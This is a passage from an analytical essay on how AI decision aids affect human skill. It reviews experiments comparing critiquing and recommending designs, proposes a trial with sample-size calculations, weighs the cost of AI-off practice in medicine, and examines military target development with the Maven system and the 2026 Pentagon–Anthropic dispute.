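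The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% on the 14 tasks, but only from the groups with AI. Someone who gets 30% of such questions right on average, as unaided people did in earlier tests, would score that low about one time in six. The group without AI therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the other groups lost. Adjusting for scores on the starting questions only partly corrects this. The comparisons among the groups with AI don't have this problem.

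### Three days with an insolvency program

*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* reports the longest of these experiments. Arnold, Sutton and colleagues trained 67 junior insolvency accountants in Australia, whose field involves deciding whether a failing company should keep trading, be sold or close. The accountants had worked in insolvency for 21 months on average, and in most firms they would not make such decisions for several more years.

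Over three days, participants worked through cases based on real companies, with client interviews and financial documents. In most cases they made a recommendation at each stage, then entered information into an expert system called INSOLVE and received its advice. They could then revise their recommendation, had to write down their reasons, and finally heard what the manager in charge had decided and why. Because everyone used a kind of critiquing routine, the experiment can't compare critiquing with recommending.

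The groups differed in how INSOLVE presented information. Some saw 25 relevant factors in alphabetical order, while others saw them arranged as experts mentally group them. Some got explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them. Before and after the training, each accountant arranged the 25 factors on a screen by how closely related they were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for its similarity to that of 14 experts, and regarded anything above 0.3 as strong agreement.

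| Version of INSOLVE | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 12 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 20 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Expert arrangement, explanations on request | 13 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Expert arrangement, automatic explanations | 22 | 0.238 | 0.274 |

The group with the plainest version moved slightly away from the experts, although its members had drafted their own answers and received plenty of feedback. This fits the nutrition result, but a change of 0.015 among twelve people could easily be due to chance. The improvement from the expert arrangement is fairly convincing, though the effect of automatic explanations is not, because the paper's p-value of 0.10 comes from a one-sided test and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.20. The firms also sent staff to whichever session suited them, so people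 were not randomly assigned to groups.

Agreeing with experts about how factors relate is not the same as being able to judge a company. On the last afternoon, the accountants repeated, without INSOLVE, two cases from the first day, and many found them very simple. How well they did on these cases would have been the more interesting result, but the paper reports results only for the arrangements. A fair test would also have needed new cases, because the accountants had already seen these two.

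### Do people draft carelessly when a check is coming?

Producing an answer may be worse practice when a person expects it to be corrected than when they have to take responsibility for it. This can be tested in breast screening, where software has traditionally provided a second look, marking suspicious areas after the reader has searched the X-ray image alone.

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019), 52 people who were not radiologists searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images knowing that marks would follow, and 100 without marks. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at significantly less of the image when they knew marks were coming. With marks, they found more of the clusters that the software marked, and did about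 as well on those it missed as they did without marks (p=0.38).

People therefore searched less thoroughly, but the experiment did not show that they missed anything as a result. Experts responsible for patients may be more careful, while professionals who have used the software every day for years may be less careful than new users. The concern for skill is that less thorough searching may give less practice. In the illustrative model of disuse, each draft might count as only part of an unaided case.

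In the nutrition experiment, people's first answers were no worse when the AI's recommendation sometimes followed. But they did not know which questions would come with a recommendation, so they had little reason to save effort. This suggests that a critic could keep people making an effort by commenting on only some cases, chosen unpredictably, so that they can't count on a correction. Some mistakes would then go uncorrected, which may be unacceptable with real patients.

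Another remedy is to have the software respond only when people ask about a particular point. In Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), *Suspicious minds*, a mark appeared only when the person clicked on a spot that already looked suspicious. People then looked at about as much of the image as they did without software (66% against 65%). The software no longer narrowed their search, but it also no longer helped them find clusters (they found 66% with it and 67% without it). Studies with radiologists have found that this kind of software does help, so the lack of benefit may be due more to the use of beginners and artificial images than to the design.

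However, searching first still seems better than having marks on the screen from the start. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets overall when they searched before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also cites work suggesting that people rely too heavily on marks mainly when these appear at the start. These results concern performance with the aid, but a person who searches the whole image first, even hastily, at least practises searching.

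Any answer-first design may be weakest in hard cases. De Jong describes an earlier experiment in which people engaged with such a design when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If clinicians behave the same way, they will write careful answers in cases they already know how to handle and token answers in difficult ones, where they most need practice.

### Does a critic replace self-checking?

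A person who drafts carefully might still stop reviewing the draft if a critic always does it for them.

de Jong raises this possibility and adds that repeated prompts may wear off, as warnings on a computer do when people learn to dismiss them. A person could then end up with neither good self-checking nor much benefit from the prompts. De Jong offers this as an open question, and there seems to be no direct evidence on it. Some evidence points the other way, since people who got feedback about their own thinking in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) copied fewer answers and later did better alone.

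Whether people keep checking their own work probably depends on what the critic does when it finds nothing wrong. If it always comments, people learn to expect a correction. If it comments only when something is wrong, they start to take silence as approval, as with the green tick in the Nairobi clinics. One way to keep people checking is to ask them, before the critic responds, which part of their answer they trust least. They then have to look for a weakness themselves, and the critic can respond to their doubt as well as to the answer.

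Self-checking is easy to measure, but studies of critiquing aids rarely measure it. Researchers could give people drafts containing planted errors and count how many they find without help. They could also return people's own drafts from a month earlier to see whether they catch the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

### Which kind of critique should preserve skill best?

Designers use "critiquing" for several arrangements that leave different amounts of work to the person.

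| What the aid does after the person has answered | What the person still has to do | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on errors only | Find the right answer and repair the draft | Explanations without an answer taught as much as expert feedback |
| Comments on errors and gives the answer | Understand why the draft was wrong | People learned more than with no AI, but not significantly more than with an ordinary recommendation |
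| Gives its own answer as a second opinion | Compare two answers and work out which is better | People learned no more than from hearing "right" or "wrong" |

The emergency physician with the chest-pain patient might list a heart attack, a clot in the lung and acid reflux, but not a tear in the main artery. A second opinion would show a different list, and the physician would have to spot what was new. A comment with the answer would say that the list omits a torn artery and explain which findings suggest one. A comment on errors only would point out that none of the three diagnoses explains why the patient's blood pressure differs between the two arms. The physician would then have to think of the torn artery, and so exercise the ability to produce an answer, which a recommending aid leaves unused.

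An aid that comments only on errors should therefore best preserve the ability to produce an answer. The person produces an answer twice, first in the draft and again in the repair, and the repair focuses on whatever they missed. This is a prediction, since the supporting experiments involved lay people learning facts about food and students practising mathematics. No one has tested the design on experienced professionals over months.

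But the design is slow, and a physician who still can't think of the torn artery after the comment needs the answer at once. A sensible version would reveal the answer after a second attempt, or immediately when delay is dangerous. The critic can also be wrong, and a vague comment that sends someone looking for a mistake they didn't make may waste more time than a wrong answer they can reject.

A critic that always supplies the full answer could end up working like a recommending aid, because users may learn that any draft, however poor, gets them the answer, and type whatever is fastest. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who repeatedly had an assistant check or fix their code, and then scored lowest on the quiz, may have done something similar. Software could detect this habit by tracking the time people spend on their drafts and the quality of those drafts. If both fall while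 the final answers stay good, people have probably stopped trying.

The second opinion has the weakest evidence for preserving skill, although it is probably the easiest to build, because a company can simply delay the answer of an existing recommending aid. Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice relied less on wrong advice, and they suggest that these people may have reflected more on what they already knew without learning anything from the AI. A hospital could therefore adopt this design to reduce automation bias, but should not assume that it also protects against deskilling.

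### A trial that would compare them

A good trial would randomly assign professionals to five groups: no aid, a recommending aid, and each of the three kinds of critique. Assigning cases instead would give each professional a mixture of aids, so nobody could tell which aid had changed their skills. All the aids should use the same model, so they differ only in what they show and when.

The trial should last at least a year, because a loss of skill through disuse might be hard to see after three months. Everyone would take a test without the aid at the start, after three months and after a year. They would write their own answers to new cases, and experts who did not know which group each person was in would mark them. *Verification Learning Theory* sets a similarly strict standard, under which people must judge new claims on topics they have not practised, months later and without the assistant.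 In a separate task, participants would look for errors in drafts, to measure self-checking.

Scores with the aid on can't replace these tests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They consistently did better with the AI than they did alone afterwards. Participants who never asked for help improved substantially, which is also a reason to include a group with no aid.

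After a year, the researchers would withdraw the aids and test everyone again, on the first day without them and six weeks later. A group that did badly on the first day but recovered within six weeks of ordinary work would have had a temporary disruption or a loss that practice quickly repairs. A group still behind after six weeks would have a more serious problem.

The pattern of results would show which step of the argument fails:

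- If all three critiquing groups stayed level with the group that had no aid and the recommending group fell behind, drafting an answer would be what preserves skill, and the form of the comment would matter little.
- If only the group with comments on errors held up, drafting alone would not be enough.
- If the critiquing groups wrote good answers but missed more of the planted errors, the aid would be protecting generative skill at the expense of self-checking.
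- If the daily drafts were much worse than the test answers, people would still have the skill but would be drafting carelessly because a check was coming.

The main difficulty is finding enough people. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's starting and final scores. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If r is 0.7, each group would need about 65 people to detect a difference of 0.35, the gap Buçinca's team found between the best contrastive explanation and the ordinary one. Each group would need about 312 people to detect a difference of 0.16, the gap between answering first and getting the ordinary recommendation.

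A trial with five groups would therefore need roughly 330 professionals in the favourable case and 1,560 in the unfavourable one. The Polish colonoscopy study had 19 endoscopists. A trial with three groups (no aid, a recommending aid, and comments on errors only) would still answer the most important question, and would need about 200 people to detect the larger difference.

The staggered schedules that Wang and Baiocchi propose would need even more people for this purpose. With 100 clinicians and five periods, their formulas would assign about 15 never to use the aid, 12 to use it throughout, 42 to start on different dates and 30 to stop on different dates. On the last date, the estimate of the skilling effect would depend on only about nine clinicians who had just lost the aid and 15 who had never had it. Their design suits an organisation that also wants to know how the benefits of an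 aid change over time. If lost skill is the main concern, short tests that everyone takes with the aid off make better use of the participants.

Such tests also give participants a little practice, which could slow the decline that the researchers want to measure. To check for this, half of each group could skip the test at three months. If they did worse at the end than those who had taken it, the testing itself would have helped preserve the skill.

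## What else keeps a skill alive, and when is it worth the cost?

Many hospitals and firms have already bought an aid that gives its answer first, and most will probably keep it. They can still have staff do some cases without the aid, practise on simulated ones or take tests. Managers can keep separate records of aided and unaided results, and the software can show people how heavily they rely on it.

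### Working with the aid off

In AI-off practice, a person does the whole task, searching, weighing the evidence and deciding on a real case with real consequences. There is some evidence from outside medicine that this helps maintain skill. Pilots who make frequent landings fly more precisely than those who make few, and Volz's students who went back to the slide rule every fourth week finished close to the level of those who never stopped using it.

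The evidence from colonoscopy is harder to interpret. After the software arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their unaided detection fell anyway. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, for three years, and their unaided detection did not fall. One AI-free day a week would hardly have prevented the Polish decline if it was a true loss of skill, and more practice was not the remedy if the cause was carelessness or the changes at the centres that winter.

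This kind of practice also puts patients at a disadvantage if the software helps. Estimates of how much it helps vary widely. A meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in ordinary practice found no improvement in detection, as cited by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, the 2026 position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE).

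| Comparison | Extra patients with an adenoma found, per 100 colonoscopies with the software |
|---|---|
| Non-randomised studies of ordinary practice | No improvement |
| Polish endoscopists, AI-on against AI-off days | 2.9 |
| US veterans' facilities with and without the device | 4.9 |
| 44 randomised trials | 8.0 |

Suppose an endoscopist does 500 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for one in ten. On these figures, between none and four patients a year would leave with an adenoma that the software would have helped to find. Most of those adenomas would be tiny. For advanced adenomas, the gap in the randomised trials was 1.2 per 100, which means this endoscopist would miss fewer than one patient a year, but a hospital with 20 such endoscopists would miss about 12.

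Working unaided has little downside when the software can check the work afterwards. A radiologist can read an X-ray alone, then run the program before sending the report, which only takes extra time. An endoscopist would have to examine the bowel twice to get the same check.

Patients who opt out of AI may give clinicians some practice working unaided, without anyone having to withhold the aid. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists recommendations by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, including that hospitals tell patients about AI and let them opt out. However, results from these cases would be a poor measure of clinicians' skill, because patients who refuse AI may differ from those who accept it.

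### Simulated and old cases

In simulation, people practise on a virtual or physical model, so no patient goes without the aid. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology Training (2005–2025)* recommends simulation for rare, dangerous situations, because trainees can repeat them and get feedback each time. It requires equipment and takes staff away from patients.

A few practice sessions a year are probably not enough to maintain a skill. The long-haul pilots in the German experiments flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues despite four simulator sessions a year, and refresher training on instrument failures had not visibly helped the pilots in the 747 study. Davenport (2025), in *Deskilling Healthcare*, points out that private pilots have no recurrent training while their aircraft become more automated. He suspects that they lose more skill than airline pilots, but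 gives no measurements.

People whose work is mainly judgement, such as doctors and auditors, can practise without a simulator by working through old cases and comparing their answers with the known outcomes. This also gives them the feedback that Volz's students lacked.

People practicing on old cases know it is an exercise and may concentrate harder than they do on the job. If their problem is that they look less carefully at work, they can still score well in a simulator, and more simulation will not fix it.

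### Tests and separate records

Testing people without the AI aid mainly helps an organisation detect skill loss, although it also gives staff a little practice. ECRI's list includes regular skill assessments and evaluations of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning.

The separate records that van de Sande and colleagues want take little effort to keep. They can show that a department is getting worse, but they can't show much about one doctor. Suppose an endoscopist's unaided detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the Polish average did. By the usual formula, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in three months before the software came. At that pace, collecting each set would take nearly five years.

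Testing everyone on the same cases takes far fewer people and cases, because nobody gets easier patients than anyone else. But the cases have to be hard. Troya's participants found nearly every polyp, so a test using those videos could hardly show a decline in a good endoscopist's skill.

Hospitals also need doctors to work with the AI off some of the time, or there will be no unaided results to record. If doctors choose when to switch it off, they may pick easy days, which would make their unaided performance look better than it is. The Polish centres avoided this by using the date to decide whether the software was on or off.

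### Showing people how much they rely on the aid

An easier approach is to leave the aid on and tell people what they are handing over to it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026) tested this on 704 adults in the United Kingdom. They did ten practice problems on fractions, seeing the correct solution after each, then did six more without help.

One group had no AI. The other four had a chat assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. In two of these groups, people got a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. A bar showed how much of the work they had done themselves. The messages never told anyone to ask for less help.

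The researchers also tested a reward in two groups. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
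|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

People who got the feedback did about as well on the final test as people who had never had AI. But the group with AI and no feedback scored only three points below the group without AI, which could easily be due to chance, so there was hardly any loss to recover from.

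The effect of the feedback itself is small and uncertain. The two groups that received it averaged about 65.5% on the test, and the other two groups with AI averaged 60%. The difference is about a third of a question on a six-question test. The article reports it as significant (p=0.030), but that p-value comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. Part of the difference comes from the poor score of the group that had only the points.

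The feedback mainly reduced repeat requests for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with the feedback (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). Across all the groups with AI, people who had just asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. People who got only the points consulted the assistant less, including for hints, and reported more effort than people who got the feedback, but they learned no more.

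The researchers tested people minutes after they had practised, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. They suggest that the assistant did so little harm, compared with Liu's trials on the same kind of problem, because people had to ask for the full answer. Fewer than 40% of the group with AI alone ever did, whereas most people in one of Liu's trials said they had used the assistant mainly for answers. A recommending aid could copy this by showing its answer only when the user clicks a button.

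Feedback takes nothing away from patients, since everyone keeps the aid. The equivalent message for a clinician might report how often they had accepted the software's answer unchanged that week. Some pilots reportedly avoid flying by hand for fear of being flagged, and clinicians who think a supervisor reads their figures might similarly override good advice to look independent. The message should therefore probably go only to the person it describes.

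### What professional bodies, hospitals and regulators advise

The ESGE curriculum is the most detailed professional guidance so far for any of the groups discussed here. A task force of 25 drafted six statements and voted on them anonymously in February 2025, together with three computer engineering advisers and a larger panel. All six statements reached the required 80% agreement in the first round.

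| Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Endoscopists need a basic understanding of AI | 90% |
| Societies and others should develop training with approved systems | 99% |
| Endoscopists should know the biases that affect work with AI | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
| Centres should monitor quality indicators such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI | 92% |

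Mori and colleagues write that centres might need a washout period, a time without the AI software, to see how it has affected their endoscopists, and might consider removing a system that has unwanted effects. They do not say how long the washout should last, how large a fall in performance should worry a centre, or how many colonoscopies it would take to detect one.

These are expert opinions. The task force found no prospective studies good enough to grade the evidence in the usual way. For lack of evidence, it also declined to say whether trainees should start with AI or learn basic skills first, although the first statement leans towards basic skills.

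Hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, Diaz (2026) reported in October in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. The clearest rule is at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York. Its chief medical and information officer, Sam Amirfar, requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use a tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This should prevent never-skilling, but it does nothing about a skill that fades later unless the hospital repeats the check. Banner Health, another American hospital system, also focuses on the stage when skills are first learned. It scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

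Some health systems now design an off switch for an AI tool before they launch it (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). The switch protects patients only if staff can do the work without the tool. A hospital that plans for one therefore has a practical reason to schedule AI-off practice, and a drill with the switch would both test it and give staff that practice.

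Aviation regulators gave similar advice years earlier. In a January 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued comparable advice the same year. Both documents are recommendations, and they seem to have had limited effect, judging by the survey of airlines twelve years later.

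### Skills that nobody misses

In an American survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Denmark's Council on Ethics fears that the spread of AI could lead to worse doctors, according to *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026).

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once had the same fear about keyhole and robotic surgery. He told a Newsweek conference that he had worried younger surgeons learning these techniques would be helpless when something went wrong. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he recalled thinking (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening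 the abdomen.

His example is a good reason to doubt that every lost skill harms patients. Practising an operation that surgeons rarely need leaves a trainee less time for the one they perform every day. But the example depends on several favourable conditions. Surgeons usually see a serious complication while the patient is still on the table. During the transition, hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could open an abdomen. And the new methods eventually dealt with the emergencies that had required the old skill, though Chehade said this of "many" complications, not all, and added that the profession has to work towards such solutions.

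A diagnostic aid that gives a wrong answer differs on the first point, because the error has no immediate visible sign such as bleeding. The patient goes home with the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor may never learn of the mistake.

Other doctors accept that some skills will go and try to identify which must stay. Eric Poon of Duke Health asked at the same conference, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises one answer, from the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who argue that doctors must still weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, even if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. This seems right but incomplete. A doctor who can no longer think of the alternatives to a diagnosis may be unable to weigh it properly, and so may answer for a decision that the software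 in effect made.

### A test for whether a skill is worth keeping

Whether an organisation should pay to keep a skill depends on how often the aid fails, whether anyone notices, how much damage a failure does and how long people would need to relearn the skill.

An aid can fail by becoming unavailable or by giving a wrong answer. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) lists software glitches, network outages and integration errors as ways a doctor can lose a tool when it is needed most. Everyone notices an outage and only has to cope with it, but people need some of the skill just to notice a wrong answer. Relearning time matters most when an organisation loses an aid for good, for instance because the seller withdraws it. Staff can safely let a skill lapse if they can relearn it in a week, but not if they need two years, as the Finnish accountants did.

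The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital department handles 12,000 cases a year with a recommending aid. Without the aid, clinicians who have kept their skill get 10% of cases wrong, and those who have lost it get 25% wrong. The aid is unavailable for 1% of cases and wrong in 2%. Skilled clinicians notice 40% of its wrong answers, unskilled clinicians notice 10%, and everyone corrects the mistakes they notice. Once in ten years the department loses the aid for good, and the unskilled clinicians' error rate then falls steadily from 25% to 10% over two months.

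| Source of error (invented figures) | Errors a year, skill kept | Errors a year, skill lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aid unavailable, 120 cases | 12 | 30 |
| Aid wrong, 240 cases | 144 | 216 |
| Extra errors while relearning, averaged over ten years | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 156 | 261 |

Keeping the skill prevents 105 errors a year. Most of them are wrong answers that a skilled clinician would have caught.

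Suppose the department keeps the skill by doing 5% of cases, or 600 a year, with the aid off. Skilled clinicians get 10% of these wrong, compared with 1.2% with the aid, which means about 53 more errors a year. The practice still prevents roughly twice as many errors as it causes. At 10% of cases, it would cause as many as it prevents.

Whether the AI-off cases are worthwhile depends on the assumptions. If relearning took two years instead of two months, keeping the skill would prevent 270 errors a year, enough to justify even much more practice. If skilled clinicians were no better than the others at noticing wrong answers, keeping the skill would prevent only 33 errors a year, and the AI-off cases would do more harm than good.

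A more accurate aid weakens the case for AI-off practice because there are fewer mistakes to catch and patients lose more when the aid is off. If it were wrong in only 0.2% of cases, keeping the skill would prevent about 40 errors a year, while 600 AI-off cases would cause 59, so simulation would be the better choice. If the department had 40 clinicians and one day each in a simulator were enough, it would use about one working day for each error prevented. That would be worthwhile if the errors are serious, but not if most are trivial.

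The example gives every error the same weight, but an outage can hit a whole hospital during an emergency, and those errors may deserve much more. The example also assumes that 5% of cases would be enough to keep a skill intact. Nobody knows the right figure for any profession discussed here, and it is the number a department would most need before setting a schedule.

A department could also keep the skill in only a few people. This would work well for outages and the loss of the aid, because everyone would know when to call them. It would do little about wrong answers from the aid, since a clinician who doesn't notice the error has no reason to call anyone.

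## What would target developers lose, and when would it matter?

An analyst who builds the case for a wrong target may never learn that it was wrong. Nobody appears to have measured whether target developers lose skill when software helps them, so the argument about them depends on what their work consists of, how much of it software has taken over, and how closely it resembles the professions that researchers have studied.

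### What a target developer produces

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's public targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might attack or otherwise act against. A terrorist group's accountant, a website and a mobile radar can all be targets. Because the definition depends on function, an analyst who has found a building and measured its coordinates must still establish what it does for the adversary before it counts as a target.

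Targeting follows a repeating cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop and rank targets, and planners work out which weapons or other means suit each target. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and the staff assess the result. Target developers do most of their work in the second phase but keep updating their files throughout.

Target developers are supposed to work from the whole to the part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives the example of an adversary's fuel supply, which is a target system. A single fuel site within it is a target, and the site's distillation units may be critical elements, the parts it needs to do its main job. An analyst who starts with the site alone cannot tell how much its loss would matter, since the adversary may have five others.

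*CTDA Certification*, a course on cyber targets from the training company CSFI, divides the work into three levels of depth, with a written statement at several steps. The table combines those steps with the doctrine's checks and other requirements.

| Step | Question to answer | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the target system | What does this capability depend on? | Producing |
| Statement of function | What does this place, person or thing do? | Producing |
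| Statement of significance | Why would the adversary miss it? | Producing |
| Statement of expectation | What would an attack change, and how would the adversary react? | Producing |
| Intelligence requirements | What is unknown or out of date, and how could someone find out? | Producing |
| Aimpoint | Exactly where is the part that matters? | Measuring |
| Vetting | Does the intelligence support the file? | Checking |
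| Validation | Does the target serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war? | Checking |

Developers put the results and their sources in an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that the folder has to show, for example, that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store that only civilians visit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require developers to document their reasoning so that someone else could repeat it. Intelligence agencies then vet the folder.

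Vetting and validation start from a finished case. Reviewers can see that a source is weak or a photograph is old, but the file contains only one account of the building, so they have to think of the alternatives themselves. Generative skill in this job is largely the ability to think of those alternatives at the start. An analyst who sees lorries arriving at a warehouse every night should think of ammunition, but also of flour or smuggled cigarettes, and then work out what evidence would distinguish them.

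Analysts have less time to develop targets in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations. The same standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that developers may describe such a target in less detail before an attack. An analyst with only an hour has to rely on what they already know about the adversary, and they probably learned much of it by writing cases when they had more time.

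### What the software now does

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It is part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in December 2017 to use AI to detect objects in drone video over Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The detection software is a cueing aid that marks vehicles and people. The Smart System combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen.

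Language models have since taken on more of the work. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted and analysed information inside Maven. Capital Brief, relaying The Washington Post, described Maven as providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation in the Iran war of 2026, with Claude embedded in it. A system that ranks targets is a recommending aid, because the ranking is a judgement about which targets matter most. But the evidence for the ranking comes from a newspaper's sources, and the public accounts do not explain how it works or whether analysts see it before or after forming a view.

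In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. If Abraham's sources were right, these officers did little to check the system's output.

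None of these accounts describes software that criticises a case an analyst has written. An anonymous American official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) has a rule that happens to allow this use. The official refuses to see any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. An analyst could follow this rule by writing the whole product and then asking the AI to criticise it, or by asking the AI to write it.

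Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Some of the new users will never have developed a target without it, so for them the risk is never-skilling. But not all users work on targets, and the reports do not give the number who do.

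Harper also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 342 a day. If preparing or updating each file took an analyst four hours (an invented figure), the work would occupy about 170 analysts on eight-hour shifts every day. Many of the targets were presumably listed before the war, because regional commands maintain target lists in peacetime. Even so, staff working at this pace would have little time to practice developing targets by hand. The number of strikes is also a poor measure of good targeting, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against "simply servicing a list of targets".

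The training officials describe is in how to use AI. In July 2026, a Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, and the official with the rule about AI wants to force staff to learn "a different skill". None of the officials quoted in these reports mentions practice or testing without the tools.

The military has a precedent for testing people regularly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3505.01A* (2009) required anyone who measured target coordinates to be certified and able to show proficiency "on a continuing basis". Measurement is easy to mark because a coordinate is either accurate enough or not. The same principle applies to judgements about what a warehouse is for, but those would be harder to mark.

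### When the connection goes, or the supplier does

Jamming, a cut cable or a cyberattack could disconnect analysts from Maven. Everyone would notice, and the commands would still have the folders they had already prepared. The staff would mainly be slower to update those folders and add new targets. They might not be able to go back to older software, because Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. The Pentagon is trying to make such outages rarer. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the conference that Harper covered that the military needs secure computing power in its priority regions and in containers close to the fighting.

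In 2026 the American government removed a tool that its own analysts were using. Anthropic wanted its contracts to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". In late February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

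Very little seems to have stopped working. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the order, according to a CBS News report cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Pentagon's Anthropic products (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). A few days later, a Marine colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the Marine Corps would use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton, 2026).

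In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90% of the military's classified use of Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld the designation later that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline because Claude was built into several systems, 정 wrote. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, said the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools.

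None of these reports mentions a targeting task that analysts had to do by hand in the meantime. The Pentagon might not have announced one, but it also had no need to create one, because it could keep using the old model until a new one was ready. The episode therefore tested how quickly the Pentagon could replace one model with another, not whether target developers could work without any. Analysts might have had to do that if the supplier had cut off access overnight.

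Users may still have lost something in the change. People who have worked with a model for months learn roughly where it goes wrong, and they have to start again with a new one. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he gave no figures on accuracy. Users can judge speed and convenience on the first day, but they need much longer to find out which mistakes a model makes.

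He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. If the Pentagon keeps several available, losing one becomes a minor problem, and there is less need to maintain unaided skill in case a model is withdrawn. Having several models offers less protection against wrong answers, since they are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion from the same outdated photograph.

### Errors that nobody notices

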